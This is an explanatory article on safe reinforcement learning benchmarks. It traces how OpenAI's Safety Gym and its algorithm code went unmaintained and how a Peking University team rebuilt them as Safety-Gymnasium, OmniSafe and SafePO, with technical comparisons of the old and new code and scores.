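# University groups as maintainers of safety benchmarks that AI labs abandoned

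## Safety Gym, its abandonment and the Peking University replacements

In safe reinforcement learning (safe RL), a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to earn reward while keeping the harm it causes below a set limit. Researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of simulated tasks with fixed scoring rules. In November 2019, OpenAI released one such benchmark, Safety Gym, along with code for several algorithms to run on it, and later stopped maintaining both. PKU-Alignment, a team at Peking University, wrote Safety-Gymnasium to replace the simulated tasks (the "environments") and OmniSafe to replace the algorithms.

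### Safe RL and its formal model

The mistakes an agent makes while learning by trial and error hardly matter in a simulator, but a factory robot arm that moves erratically early in its training can hit somebody.

The obvious way to discourage an agent from doing damage is to subtract a penalty from its reward each time it does, but the right size of penalty is hard to choose in advance. OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019), gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In a made-up case, each trip earns 10, a reckless driving style gives 12 trips and 2 collisions a day, and a careful style gives 8 trips a day and one collision every ten days. With a fine of 15, the reckless car nets 90 a day and the careful car 78.5, so training favours recklessness. With a fine of 30, the careful car wins, 77 to 60. The crossover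 is near 21, which the designer could find only by measuring both styles first. In constrained RL, the version of safe RL that OpenAI adopted, the designer instead sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the agent meets it.

The standard model of this set-up is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, define it in a form equivalent to

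$$\max_{\pi}\; J^R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J^C_i(\pi)\le b_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,m.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing an action $a_t$ in the state $s_t$ at time step $t$. The quantity $J^R(\pi)$ is the reward the policy can expect to collect:

$$J^R(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

$R$ is the reward for a single step, and $\gamma$, which is at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over random starting states, the policy's random choices and the environment's responses. $J^C_i(\pi)$ is the same sum with the $i$-th cost function $C_i$ in place of $R$, $b_i$ is the limit on that cost, and $m$ is the number of limits. For the car, $R$ is trip income, $C_1$ counts collisions and $b_1$ is the number of collisions the designer will accept.

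OpenAI's experiments used a simpler version. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper by Ray, Achiam and Amodei behind the release, drops the discount, uses episodes of finite length and combines every kind of harm into one cost, which is 1 on a time step when the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise. A limit of 25, the figure Ji and colleagues later used, therefore allows an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode. A policy can satisfy that limit and still have some episodes with far more. CMDPs have variants that restrict the worst cases, but OpenAI did not use them for its benchmark results.

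The Lagrangian method implements the adjustable fine by training the policy to maximise $J^R(\pi)-\lambda\,(J^C(\pi)-d)$, where $d$ is the cost limit and $\lambda\ge 0$ is the fine. A second update raises $\lambda$ while the cost exceeds $d$ and lowers it while the cost is below $d$.

Some people working on AI safety did not think constraints were the right tool. Somebody still has to write the cost function, and a badly written one produces an unsafe agent, so they argued that constraints only moved the problem to the cost function. Ray and colleagues replied that a system can learn costs from human judgments, just as it can learn rewards. They also conjectured that a learned cost for striking a person would carry over from one task to the next better than a learned reward for assembling widgets.

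### What OpenAI released

Alex Ray, Joshua Achiam and Dario Amodei published Safety Gym on 21 November 2019. Each of its ready-made environments combines a robot, a task and a level of difficulty. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat plane. Car has two separately driven wheels, so even going straight takes some coordination. Doggo is a four-legged robot with three controls per leg. The tasks are to reach a series of target areas (Goal), press a series of highlighted buttons (Button) or push a box to a series of targets (Push).

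What makes these environments tests of safety is the clutter:

- Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot should not enter. They do not physically block it.
- Vases are fragile objects that it should not touch or move.
- Pillars are rigid obstacles.
- Gremlins are moving objects that it must avoid.
- In the Button task, pressing a wrong button also incurs a cost.

Level 0 has no clutter, level 1 has some and level 2 has a lot. Three robots, three tasks and three levels make 27 environments. Researchers use the 18 at levels 1 and 2 to measure progress in safe RL, and the 9 at level 0 to check that an algorithm can do the task at all. The software randomises the layout at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot rely on a memorised route. Users can also build their own environments from the same parts.

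The algorithm code, Safety Starter Agents, let other researchers rerun OpenAI's own experiments. These compared two ordinary RL algorithms (PPO and TRPO), Lagrangian versions of both, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), a safe RL algorithm that Achiam and others had published in 2017. On average across the 18 environments, with ordinary PPO set to 1 on every measure, Lagrangian PPO had a return of only 0.24 but cut violations of the cost limit to 0.026. CPO had a return of 0.784 and violations of 0.593, so its higher return came largely from exceeding the limit. Achiam was thus reporting that his own algorithm was worse than a simpler method at keeping within the limit, its main purpose, which shows the value of a common benchmark.

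OpenAI released Safety Gym because there was no standard benchmark. Earlier papers had used different environments and different ways of scoring, and Ray and colleagues complained that this made it hard to tell which methods were promising. In its announcement, OpenAI also hoped that developers would measure the safety of their systems as routinely as performance, that governments might draw on such measures for standards, and that AI developers would collaborate on safety through "open, shared systems". A benchmark can serve these purposes only if people can still run it some years later.

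### What "abandoned" means here

OpenAI left Safety Gym's code public on GitHub but added a status line at the top of the README marking it as an archive with "no updates expected". The line appears in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym* record, a February 2024 entry in a public index of open-source software. SourcePulse's *safety-gym by openai*, a page on a similar site, still listed the project as an archive in March 2026, and SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents by openai* gives the same status for the algorithm code.

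The exact date of the label is not on record. OpenAI must have added it between the release and 2 April 2023, because changing the README requires a push (an upload of changes) and the last push in the Ecosyste.ms entry is from that day. OpenAI may have added it before or after the Peking University team started its first repository in November 2022, so the label alone cannot show that the team was responding to an announced withdrawal.

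OpenAI's reason for abandoning Safety Gym is not on record either. The README contains none, and the 2019 announcement has nothing about ending support. The company's turn towards language models is a possible reason, but this is a guess.

A README label is also weaker than GitHub's formal archive setting, which makes a repository read-only. Ecosyste.ms lists AI Safety Gridworlds, an older set of safety environments from Google DeepMind, as formally archived. The practical difference for users is small, since maintainers are unlikely to fix bugs in either case.

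And things do break, because Safety Gym depends on other software that went on changing or lost its own maintainers:

- mujoco-py, OpenAI's link between the Python programming language and the MuJoCo physics simulator. Safety Gym needs a version from October 2019, according to the Peking University team's README, which Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium* entry reproduces. Ji and colleagues date the end of updates and support to 2021. Ecosyste.ms does list a push in December 2023, though a push need not be a working update, and its snapshots place the formal archiving of mujoco-py between 10 and 30 May 2026, with 427 issues still open.
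- Gym, OpenAI's general interface for RL environments. A notice on the documentation site of Gym describes it as unmaintained since 2022 and incompatible with version 2.0 of NumPy, a basic library for numerical work in Python.
- TensorFlow 1, the machine-learning library under Safety Starter Agents. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *OmniSafe*, describe it as deprecated for years, and add that OpenAI had not updated the algorithm code since its release.

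So "abandoned" here means that OpenAI left the code where it was while the software under it aged, and installing it became a chore.

### Fork, port, reimplementation or handover

There are several ways to rescue neglected software, and they leave different people in charge. A bug fix is a small correction to the existing code. Only the owner can accept it into the original repository, so a fix to a project with no updates expected may never be merged. A fork continues a copy of the old code under a new maintainer. Somebody forked DeepMind's gridworlds, and the Ecosyste.ms entry for the fork, *levitation-opensource / ai-safety-gridworlds*, lists the original. A port adapts a program to run on different underlying software without otherwise changing its design. A reimplementation is a new program that does what the old one did. In a formal handover, the owner transfers control to a new maintainer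 and directs users to them.

Safety-Gymnasium is best described as a reimplementation, though it includes what amounts to a port of OpenAI's tasks. It keeps the robots Point, Car and Doggo and the three levels of the Goal, Button and Push tasks, but runs them on MuJoCo directly, without mujoco-py. The team uses "redesigned" in its README, "inherits and expands" in the paper and "refactoring" on the documentation page *About Safe RL*. "Refactoring" understates the changes, because it normally means tidying up code without changing what it does, and Ji and colleagues altered the physical parameters of Point and Car to stop them oscillating. They also added two robots, tasks with speed limits, tasks for several agents at once and tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. The same paper introduced SafePO, a library of 16 algorithms.

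The repository's history supports the same conclusion. A fork would normally include the original authors' contributions, but the contributor list in the Ecosyste.ms entry shows no sign of Ray, Achiam or Amodei. Only a comparison of the two programs, however, can establish how much of OpenAI's code survives in the new files.

OmniSafe uses the machine-learning library PyTorch, which cannot run the TensorFlow 1 code of Safety Starter Agents, so the team had to write the algorithms again. It also implemented many more than the handful OpenAI had released.

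No agreement between OpenAI and the team is on record. The Safety Gym README lists no successor. The Safety-Gymnasium paper has no authors from OpenAI, and its acknowledgements mention only a Chinese national research programme and a Beijing science commission. The team did not need permission, because OpenAI had released Safety Gym under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse and modify the code as long as they keep the copyright notice.

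Owners of other projects did direct users to replacements. The README of Bullet-Safety-Gym, a smaller safe RL suite by Sven Gronauer, calls the project an archive and, in the copy held by Ecosyste.ms, refers readers to Safety-Gymnasium as an actively maintained alternative. The Gym notice directs users to Gymnasium, a successor from the original Gym team, and Safety-Gymnasium uses Gymnasium as its interface. OpenAI did not direct Safety Gym users to a replacement, and nobody appointed the Peking University team to provide one.

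### The sequence of events

- 21 November 2019: OpenAI releases Safety Gym and Safety Starter Agents.
- By 2 April 2023, on an unknown date: OpenAI labels Safety Gym an archive.
- 19 November 2022: the Peking University team creates the OmniSafe repository, according to RepositoryStats' *PKU-Alignment / omnisafe*.
- 27 January 2023: the team creates the Safety-Gymnasium repository, a date that comes from Ecosyste.ms' *Safety-Gymnasium* entry.
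- May 2023: the team posts the OmniSafe preprint and submits the paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR).
- Late 2023: the Safety-Gymnasium paper appears at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in its track for datasets and benchmarks.
- September 2024: JMLR publishes the OmniSafe paper.

As of late 2026, the latest records of the repositories date from December 2025 to July 2026. All four projects were still public, and only the two from OpenAI were labelled as archived. In July 2026 PKU-Alignment still displayed the two replacements at the top of its GitHub page, under a description of the team's work as the alignment of large language models. The last push to Safety-Gymnasium was on 27 February 2025, and the last to OmniSafe was on 17 March 2025. In June 2026 OpenTrain, a site that rates research code, classed OmniSafe's maintenance as "stale".

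## What the Peking University team says about its reasons

The team says other researchers needed the software. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues write of a "notable dearth of dedicated simulation environments" for safe RL and list the shortcomings of Safety Gym, the best-known suite. It was hard to install, in part because it relied on mujoco-py, which was no longer supported and needed particular versions of a compiler. It had only three robots and three tasks, and its camera images showed little besides basic geometric shapes. The team wanted its own suite to be easy to use "so that everyone can focus on algorithm design", and users can install it with one command.

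In a footnote to this list, Ji and colleagues say that they have "no intention of attacking Safety Gym", which inspired their work, and that they hope to "give back to the entire RL community". The footnote begins with "Again", although the paper has no earlier disclaimer. Perhaps the sentence was first written in a reply to a reviewer, but this is a guess.

The case Ji and colleagues make in the OmniSafe paper is about algorithms. They acknowledge that Safety Starter Agents helped later researchers, but object that it had only four algorithms (by their count), had received no updates since its release and ran on the obsolete TensorFlow 1. They argue that the lack of a common framework was holding the field back. They had made the same argument nearly word for word in the May 2023 preprint, so the stated reasons did not change during sixteen months of review.

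The team's less formal writing is consistent with the papers. In the README of version 0.1.2, an early release of Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues wrote that they had redesigned Safety Gym "to facilitate the progress of community research". On the *Safe Navigation* page of Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the team calls Safety Gym "widely used but unmaintained". But teams write papers, READMEs and documentation to win users or persuade reviewers, and no interview with Yaodong Yang, Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang or Jiayi Zhou about the decision is on record.

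### How big the gap was

Researchers who submit a benchmark paper have to convince reviewers that the field lacks something, which gives them a reason to make the gap look large. The main complaints about OpenAI's neglected code hold up, but the one about mujoco-py is slightly overstated. In the early README, Ji and colleagues listed mujoco-py's status as "maintenance", with bug fixes still to be expected. The last change to its code was committed on 19 November 2021, so the practical difference was small.

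The claim of a "dearth" of environments is less convincing. Ji and his co-author Juntao Dai had used Sven Gronauer's suite, Bullet-Safety-Gym, for an earlier paper. The suite does not need mujoco-py because it runs on a different physics simulator. The Safety-Gymnasium paper's discussion of earlier environments and the README's comparison table both leave it out, though they include another suite, safe-control-gym.

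Similarly, the only earlier safe RL library that the team discusses in the OmniSafe paper is OpenAI's. In OmniSafe's documentation, under *Features*, the team also compares OmniSafe with Gronauer's RL-Safety-Algorithms and its own SafePO. The comparison covers 12 yes-or-no features, such as tutorials and support for custom environments. OmniSafe has all 12, SafePO has five, and the other two safe RL libraries have two each. The team chose the features, so OmniSafe's full score is unsurprising, but the older libraries' low scores suggest that a newcomer would have struggled with them. There was a gap, but it was narrower than someone who read only the two papers would think.

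### Did the team need the software for its own research?

A group that keeps testing new safe RL algorithms has a use for environments that install easily and run on current software. Several members of the team had been working on these algorithms for a year or more before they started OmniSafe in November 2022.

The earliest example is *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), by Shangding Gu, Yaodong Yang and seven others. They proposed two algorithms, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian, for training several agents at once under safety constraints. They needed benchmarks to test these algorithms, so they introduced two suites. By May 2022 Yang had also co-written a survey of the field, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

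Ji and Dai came to the subject separately. In February 2022 they and four others, including Long Yang, posted the first version of *CUP*, a paper on a safe RL algorithm. Yaodong Yang had become an author by the September version, *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022). CUP updates a policy in two steps. The first raises the expected reward but may push the cost over the limit. The second looks for the closest policy that keeps the cost within the limit. The team compared CUP with Lagrangian PPO, CPO and other algorithms, partly on OpenAI's Safety Gym.

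The best evidence of a practical need comes from *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a 2023 paper by Dai, Ji and colleagues based on work at Zhejiang University. Their algorithm, APPO, adds a second penalty to the Lagrangian method. The method's usual penalty adjusts late, so the constraint cost tends to swing above and below the limit. The second penalty grows with the square of the excess and damps the swings.

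To test APPO on four kinds of task, Dai and colleagues had to use three separate benchmarks:

- Run, with a speed limit, came from Safe MuJoCo.
- Circle, in which the agent moves around a circle without leaving a safe zone, came from Bullet-Safety-Gym.
- Goal and Button came from Safety Gym.

They note that as a result "the types of agents were not uniform". The running tasks used an Ant and a Humanoid, the circling tasks used a Ball and a Car, and the rest used Safety Gym's Point and Car. An early release of Safety-Gymnasium already had all four kinds of task in one library with a single interface, which two of its authors had lacked in their recent work.

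The dates also indicate that the research came before the software. The submission deadline for the conference that published APPO was in August 2022, three months before the team created the OmniSafe repository. An early OmniSafe README lists CUP and APPO among the supported algorithms, with a note that each paper's original author contributed the code. The links in the first Safety-Gymnasium README lead to an account called PKU-MARL, after multi-agent reinforcement learning, and not to PKU-Alignment.

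But a need for working environments explains only part of the project. CUP and APPO both report results from Safety Gym, so the old software could still be made to run in 2022, whatever trouble it gave the researchers. If they had wanted only to avoid that trouble, a private patch would have been enough. They did not need to publish tutorials or implement dozens of other people's algorithms. The earlier research also does not explain why Zhang and Zhou took part. They share first authorship of both software papers with Ji, but neither is an author of any of the earlier papers, and Zhou was a visitor to Peking University during the Safety-Gymnasium work.

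The published results count against the more cynical explanation that the team wanted a benchmark to show off its own algorithms. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, Ji and colleagues compare CUP, one of the team's algorithms, with several others. CUP kept within the cost limit on all six speed-limit tasks, but exceeded it on 9 of the 20 navigation tasks at level 1. Lagrangian PPO, which OpenAI had already tested in 2019, exceeded the limit on only 6 of those 20.

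The team's later move to language models suggests another research motive, though probably not its original reason for creating OmniSafe. An article on EEPW, a Chinese electronics news site, presents MACPO and OmniSafe as groundwork for PKU-Beaver, the team's project for training language models under safety constraints. The earlier and later work are related, since both maximise a reward while limiting a cost. But the team created the OmniSafe repository eleven days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its early README for Safety-Gymnasium is entirely about simulated robots.

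### Service to the field

The main evidence that the team wanted to help others is that much of its work was of little use to the team itself. The OmniSafe tutorial is written for three levels of reader, starting with beginners. The documentation also includes derivations of the algorithms, which the team's own specialists hardly needed. The early Safety-Gymnasium README lists testing on Windows and Mac as planned work, though a laboratory can choose the operating system for its own machines. PKU-Alignment, as the team is called on GitHub, also describes itself there as a group that "Loves Sharing and Open-Source".

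Ji and colleagues also wanted to standardise the field, an aim they state explicitly in the OmniSafe paper. This would be a service to other researchers, but it is also a bid for influence, because a group whose software becomes the standard decides which tasks count, and other groups have to cite it. The software's features do not distinguish the two motives, since a generous author and an ambitious one would both want the users that a tutorial for beginners brings in.

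### Publications

The team does not say in any of these texts that it wanted publications. Few academics would say so in a paper, so the omission is not evidence either way.

The README of version 0.1.2 has no citation request, but by version 1.0.0 Ji and colleagues had added one, with a ready-made reference to the GitHub repository. This shows that they wanted credit for the software itself, but such requests are routine in academic software and are only weak evidence of why the project began.

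SafePO and OmniSafe are both libraries of safe RL algorithms, made by largely the same people in the same year, and each is part of a different paper. The team may have built two because it wanted more papers, since a team that cared only about serving users might have put all its effort into one. But it may also have wanted both designs because they suit different users. SafePO keeps each algorithm in a single file, which helps readers see how the method works, while OmniSafe divides its algorithms into shared modules, which makes them easier to combine or extend.

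The team published its engineering work in a NeurIPS paper and a six-page JMLR paper, and universities judge researchers on their publications. Without the opportunity to publish, students would have had a much harder time justifying the work. Publication was therefore plausibly a condition for the project, but this doesn't establish that it was the purpose.

### The grants

Funders have good reason to value shared software, since one well-built tool can save work for many of the groups they support. A researcher who knows this might propose such a tool to win a grant, or build one because a grant required it. Ji and colleagues present OmniSafe as "infrastructure" that will standardise a field, a description that would suit a grant application.

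The two papers acknowledge four grants between them. The descriptions below are of the programmes in general.

| Programme and grant number | Paper | What the programme funds |
|---|---|---|
| National Key R&D Program of China, 2022ZD0114900 | Safety-Gymnasium | Research on goals that the central government has set |
| Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission, Z231100007423015 | Both | Research and development that serves the city's priorities |
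| National Natural Science Foundation of China, 62376013 | OmniSafe | Mainly basic research, much of it on topics that applicants propose |
| Young Elite Scientists Sponsorship Program of the China Association for Science and Technology, 2022QNRC003 | OmniSafe | Individual researchers early in their careers |

None of these is a programme specifically for maintaining software. Any of them could have paid for maintenance as part of a larger project, but Ji and colleagues don't give the projects' titles or say what the money was spent on. An acknowledged grant may have paid for all of the work, one author's salary, or some computer time.

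Grant numbers normally include the year of the award, so they roughly indicate timing. They suggest that the Beijing and National Natural Science Foundation grants date from 2023, after the team had started OmniSafe. The Beijing grant is the only one that both papers acknowledge, which makes its funder the strongest candidate for having prompted the whole project, but the grant was probably awarded after work had begun. This is not conclusive, since a team may begin work while an application is pending, and the other two grants appear to date from 2022. The APPO paper acknowledges none of these four grants, but it does acknowledge a different one from the National Natural Science Foundation of China, so that funder supported both the earlier research at Zhejiang University and OmniSafe.

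The existence of the grants is therefore almost the only evidence that funders wanted the software. An application or final report that listed Safety-Gymnasium or OmniSafe among the promised results would be stronger evidence.

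## Comparing the old and new code: what was repaired and what changed

Safety Gym's faults ranged from a misleading label to errors that stopped the program from running. Ji and colleagues document most of them in an appendix to the Safety-Gymnasium paper, usually with the relevant code or error message, so readers can judge how serious each one was.

### The repairs

The biggest job was replacing mujoco-py. Safety Gym relied on it for everything that involved the physics simulator, from detecting collisions to drawing images. Mujoco-py also compiles part of its own code on the user's machine, so it needed particular compiler versions. DeepMind, which bought MuJoCo in 2021, released official Python bindings for it in 2022. The team could then do without mujoco-py, but had to rewrite every part of the program that used it. One benefit was speed. Ji and colleagues report that Safety-Gymnasium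 draws images on an ordinary processor twice as fast as Safety Gym. Drawing images can still fail on servers without a display, where many researchers train their agents. In the README, Ji and colleagues tell users who have this problem to change a setting and install two extra packages.

Safety Gym also pinned NumPy to version 1.17.4, from November 2019. The appendix lists two errors under this heading:

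- A "binary incompatibility" error appears when a package compiled for a newer NumPy runs on an older one.
- An error about a missing attribute called `complex` has the opposite cause. NumPy removed that name in version 1.24, at the end of 2022, so the error appears when old code runs on a new NumPy.

A user who obeyed the pin could therefore get the first error, and a user who gave up and upgraded could get the second. Something in between, such as version 1.23, would probably have avoided both. This is a small fix for a maintainer and an irritating puzzle for everybody else. (The team pins exact versions of its own dependencies too.)

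The lidar fault sounds more serious, but it should have affected only users who had changed the default lidar setting. Agents in both suites perceive nearby objects through simulated lidar, a ring of distance readings around the robot. "Natural" lidar sends out simulated rays and measures what they hit, while "pseudo" lidar calculates the readings from the list of objects in the scene. In Safety Gym, natural lidar failed to detect low objects, presumably because the rays passed over them, and an agent cannot learn to avoid something it cannot detect. Pseudo-lidar was the default in Safety Gym, according to OpenAI's README, and is still the default in its successor, Safety-Gymnasium. On the documentation page *Objects*, the Safety-Gymnasium team warns that natural lidar makes the tasks "significantly more difficult".

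The complaint about observation ranges is minor. An environment specifies in advance the range of values each observation can take, which helps users rescale them. Safety Gym set every range to minus infinity to plus infinity. Ji and colleagues concede that this caused no errors in behaviour and was only "somewhat misleading". In the repaired version, shown for the Point robot in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage*, 16 of the 28 observations are lidar readings and now range from 0 to 1. The other 12 come from motion sensors and still have infinite ranges, which is reasonable, since acceleration has no natural maximum.

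Finally, the team made the Point and Car robots oscillate less, though the paper does not list the old and new physical parameters. At the default settings, the other repairs leave the tasks mostly unchanged, but this one changes how two of OpenAI's three robots move, so it can affect the scores.

### What survives of OpenAI's design

OpenAI put most of Safety Gym into a single class called `Engine`, which users configured with a long list of settings. The Peking University team divided the work among separate classes for robots, objects and tasks, and built each level of difficulty on the one below. The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows this for the Goal task. Level 1 enlarges the area and adds eight hazards and one vase, but hitting the vase does not count as a safety violation. Level 2 enlarges the area again, raises the numbers to ten hazards and ten vases, and counts hitting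 a vase as a violation.

The new arrangement also prevents a configuration mistake. A Safety Gym user who added an obstacle to a custom environment had to turn on its sensor and its cost separately. A user who turned on the cost but forgot the sensor would train an agent to avoid obstacles it couldn't perceive. In the template that Safety-Gymnasium's documentation provides for new objects, the sensor is on by default and only the cost is off.

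Much of OpenAI's work is still recognisable. The description of Goal level 1 is OpenAI's own sentence with "robot" changed to "agent", and several settings keep their old names. The documentation does not show how many lines of OpenAI's code remain, but the team clearly reorganised the program around task definitions taken from OpenAI.

### Cost as a separate value

A program that trains an RL agent repeatedly calls a function named `step`, passing in an action and getting back the result. In Safety Gym, `step` returned four values: the next observation, the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, and a dictionary called `info`, which contained the cost. A program that ignored `info` would still run without errors, but it would train the agent with no regard for safety.

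In Safety-Gymnasium, `step` returns six values, two more than in the old code. One of the additions is the cost. The other comes from Gym 0.26, which replaced the single end-of-episode flag with "terminated", meaning the task itself ended the episode, and "truncated", meaning time ran out. Learning algorithms need the distinction because an agent that ran out of time could have gone on collecting reward.

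Standard tools cannot handle the six values that Safety-Gymnasium's `step` returns, because Gymnasium's own `step` returns five. The team therefore exaggerates when it writes, in its guide to basic usage, that the library "exactly adheres" to Gymnasium's specification. But the library includes code that converts between the two formats, and a second version of every environment that returns the standard five values, with the cost back in `info`.

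### New robots, tasks and simulators

Safety Gym had 27 ready-made environments. Safety-Gymnasium has 60 for navigation alone, one for each combination of five robots, four tasks and three levels. Two of the robots are new. Racecar steers like a real car, with separate controls for the speed of its rear wheels and the angle of its front wheels, and Ant has four legs and eight motorised joints.

The new navigation task, Circle, had already appeared in other suites. It has a neat built-in conflict between reward and safety. Ji and colleagues define its reward $R$ and its cost $C$ as

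$$R=\frac{v\cdot(-y,\,x)}{1+\big|\,\lVert(x,y)\rVert-d\,\big|},\qquad C=\begin{cases}1&\text{if }|x|>x_{\lim}\\0&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $(x,y)$ is the robot's position, $v$ is its velocity and $d$ is the radius of the circle. The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly around the centre, and the denominator grows as the robot moves away from the circle. The limit $x_{\lim}$ cuts off the two sides of the circle, so a robot that follows the most rewarding route spends part of every lap in the forbidden area. A safe robot has to take a shortcut along each boundary.

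The velocity tasks use six simulated bodies that are standard in RL research, such as HalfCheetah and Humanoid. The agent earns reward for running and incurs a cost of 1 on every step above a speed limit. Researchers were already using tests like this, but according to the README there was no official library for them, so each group had to add the speed limit itself.

OpenAI described cameras in the Safety Gym README as "fairly minimally supported" and warned that bug fixes for them would have low priority. The new vision tasks take place in more realistic settings, including a building site and a racetrack, and the agent receives colour images with optional distance information.

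In the multi-agent velocity tasks, each agent controls a different part of one body. One agent may control Ant's front legs and another its back legs, so neither can run without the other. The agents share a reward, but each has its own costs.

The most elaborate tasks run on Isaac Gym, an Nvidia simulator that runs many copies of a task at once on a graphics processor. In one task, a robotic hand throws an object to another hand. The agent receives 398 numbers at each step and sends back 40. In one version, the safety rule is that one forefinger joint, which can bend sideways up to 20 degrees in either direction, must stay within 10 degrees.

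The last additions, the vision and Isaac Gym tasks, look less finished than the rest. The published experiments cover 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, six velocity tasks for one agent and eight for several. None is a vision or Isaac Gym task, so the paper has no reference scores for either. The updated versions of both were also too large for the Python package index, so the one-command installation does not include them, and Ji and colleagues ask users to download them by hand.

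### Does the successor still count cost as 0 or 1?

By default, Safety Gym turned any positive cost into a 1. Ji and colleagues object in their appendix that this discards information. An agent received the same cost for sending a vase flying as for nudging it, and the same cost for running into two obstacles at once as for running into one.

They kept the default anyway. It appears in Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask*, the documentation for the code that all the tasks share. The setting `constrain_indicator` is on unless the user turns it off, and while it is on, "all costs are either 1 or 0 for a given step". A more detailed system sits underneath. For a hazard of radius $r$ whose centre is at distance $h$ from the robot, Safety-Gymnasium's page on individual objects has the cost

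$$c\,(r-h)\quad\text{when } h\le r,$$

where $c$ is a scaling factor. The cost is therefore highest at the centre of the hazard and falls to zero at the edge. But the default setting turns every positive value into 1, so users only benefit from the grading if they switch the setting off. OmniSafe has a similar default in its code for model-based algorithms, where the function that calculates costs from observations has an option called `is_binary` that is on from the start.

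The published scores are also consistent with 0-or-1 costs. All 18 average costs the paper reports for the Ant robot at levels 1 and 2 of the Goal task are multiples of 0.05. Averages over 20 episodes are always multiples of 0.05 if each episode's total is a whole number. Graded costs would almost certainly not produce this pattern.

The team does not explain why it kept a default that it had criticised. A plausible reason is that changing it would have made the usual cost limit of 25 far weaker. An episode of the Goal task lasts 1,000 steps, according to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, so under the default the limit allows the robot to behave unsafely for 2.5% of the time. If costs were instead graded, with a hazard radius of 0.2 and a scaling factor of 1 (figures chosen for illustration), no step inside a single hazard could cost more than 0.2, and the robot could spend at least 125 steps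 in hazards before reaching the limit.

### Are old and new scores comparable?

Costs measured with the old and new code can't be compared directly, even though the cost rule is the same. A robot that wobbles less can pass close to a hazard without straying into it. If a 2024 paper reports a lower cost for Point than OpenAI reported in 2019, the new algorithm may be safer, or the robot may just be steadier. The simulator is also a later version, which may handle contact between objects a little differently. Doggo would be the best robot for a cross-check, because the team reports no change to its parameters.

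The two groups also scale their scores differently. OpenAI normalises against its own run of ordinary PPO, which lasted 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo. It counts only the cost above the limit, so a normalised cost of 1 means an algorithm exceeds the limit by as much as PPO does. Ji and colleagues divide the reward by that of their own PPO run and the whole cost by the limit, so a normalised cost of 1 means the algorithm is at the limit.

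For example, consider the task PointGoal1 (the Point robot, the Goal task, level 1). In the new environment, ordinary PPO has a cost of 48.2, and SafePO's Lagrangian PPO has a cost of 37.6. On the Peking University scale, the Lagrangian version scores

$$\frac{37.6}{25}\approx1.50,$$

and on OpenAI's scale it would score

$$\frac{37.6-25}{48.2-25}\approx0.54.$$

Somebody who copied figures from both papers into one table would be comparing different quantities.

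A proper test would run the same algorithm code in the old and new environments, with the same settings and many random seeds (separate training runs from different random starting points). The Safety-Gymnasium paper does not include one. The closest is in the OmniSafe paper, where Ji and colleagues write that they tested their algorithms in Safety Gym and a set of velocity tasks to confirm that the results matched the original papers. They give no figures there and refer readers to the documentation.

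Conclusions about which algorithm is safer may carry over to the new code better than the scores do. In 2019, OpenAI found that Lagrangian PPO kept within the limit much better than CPO. In the Safety-Gymnasium paper, CPO exceeded the limit on 12 of the 20 level 1 navigation tasks, and Lagrangian PPO exceeded it on six. Nine of these tasks come from Safety Gym, and CPO exceeded the limit on five of them and Lagrangian PPO on three. That difference is in the same direction, but the sample is small.

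A researcher who moves to the new environments has to rerun the older algorithms there, so a replacement for Safety Gym is of limited use without a replacement for the algorithm code.

### How SafePO and OmniSafe work

SafePO is the simpler of the team's two libraries. To add an algorithm, a developer starts from a more basic one and writes only the parts that differ. PPO, for example, reuses the code for a plain policy gradient method (which makes actions that led to high reward more likely) and changes the calculation that limits the size of each update. SafePO can also record more than 40 quantities during training, including the size of the penalty in a Lagrangian method, so users can see why a run went wrong.

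To check that the algorithms were correct, Ji and colleagues say they followed the original papers strictly, compared their code line by line with well-known open-source versions where these existed, and compared the resulting scores with those of older libraries.

OmniSafe has more layers. A component called the Adapter sits between the algorithm and the environment, and smaller components called Wrappers make adjustments such as rescaling the agent's actions. Ji and colleagues give the example of switching from an ordinary CMDP to a Sauté MDP, a variant in which the agent also observes how much of its safety budget is left. The user replaces the Adapter and can leave most of the other code unchanged. OmniSafe can also train several copies of an agent in parallel and combine what they learn.

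### SafePO against OpenAI's algorithm code

The published comparison between old and new algorithm code uses SafePO. It covers ten environments, four for navigation and six for velocity, with a cost limit of 25, ten evaluation runs and at least three random seeds. Three of the algorithms also appear in OpenAI's Safety Starter Agents:

- CPO looks, at each update, for the most rewarding policy that is close to the current one and that it predicts will stay within the limit.
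- PPO-Lag is ordinary PPO with the adjustable fine of the Lagrangian method.
- TRPO-Lag adds the same fine to TRPO, an older relative of PPO.

Ji and colleagues summarise each version by dividing its average normalised reward by its average normalised cost, and conclude that SafePO does at least as well as existing implementations. The paper also lists the scores for each task, so readers can count how often each version stayed within the limit.

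| Algorithm | Reward-to-cost ratio, SafePO | Reward-to-cost ratio, OpenAI's code | Tasks within the limit, SafePO | Tasks within the limit, OpenAI's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 0.56 | 0.27 | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.64 | 0.41 | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
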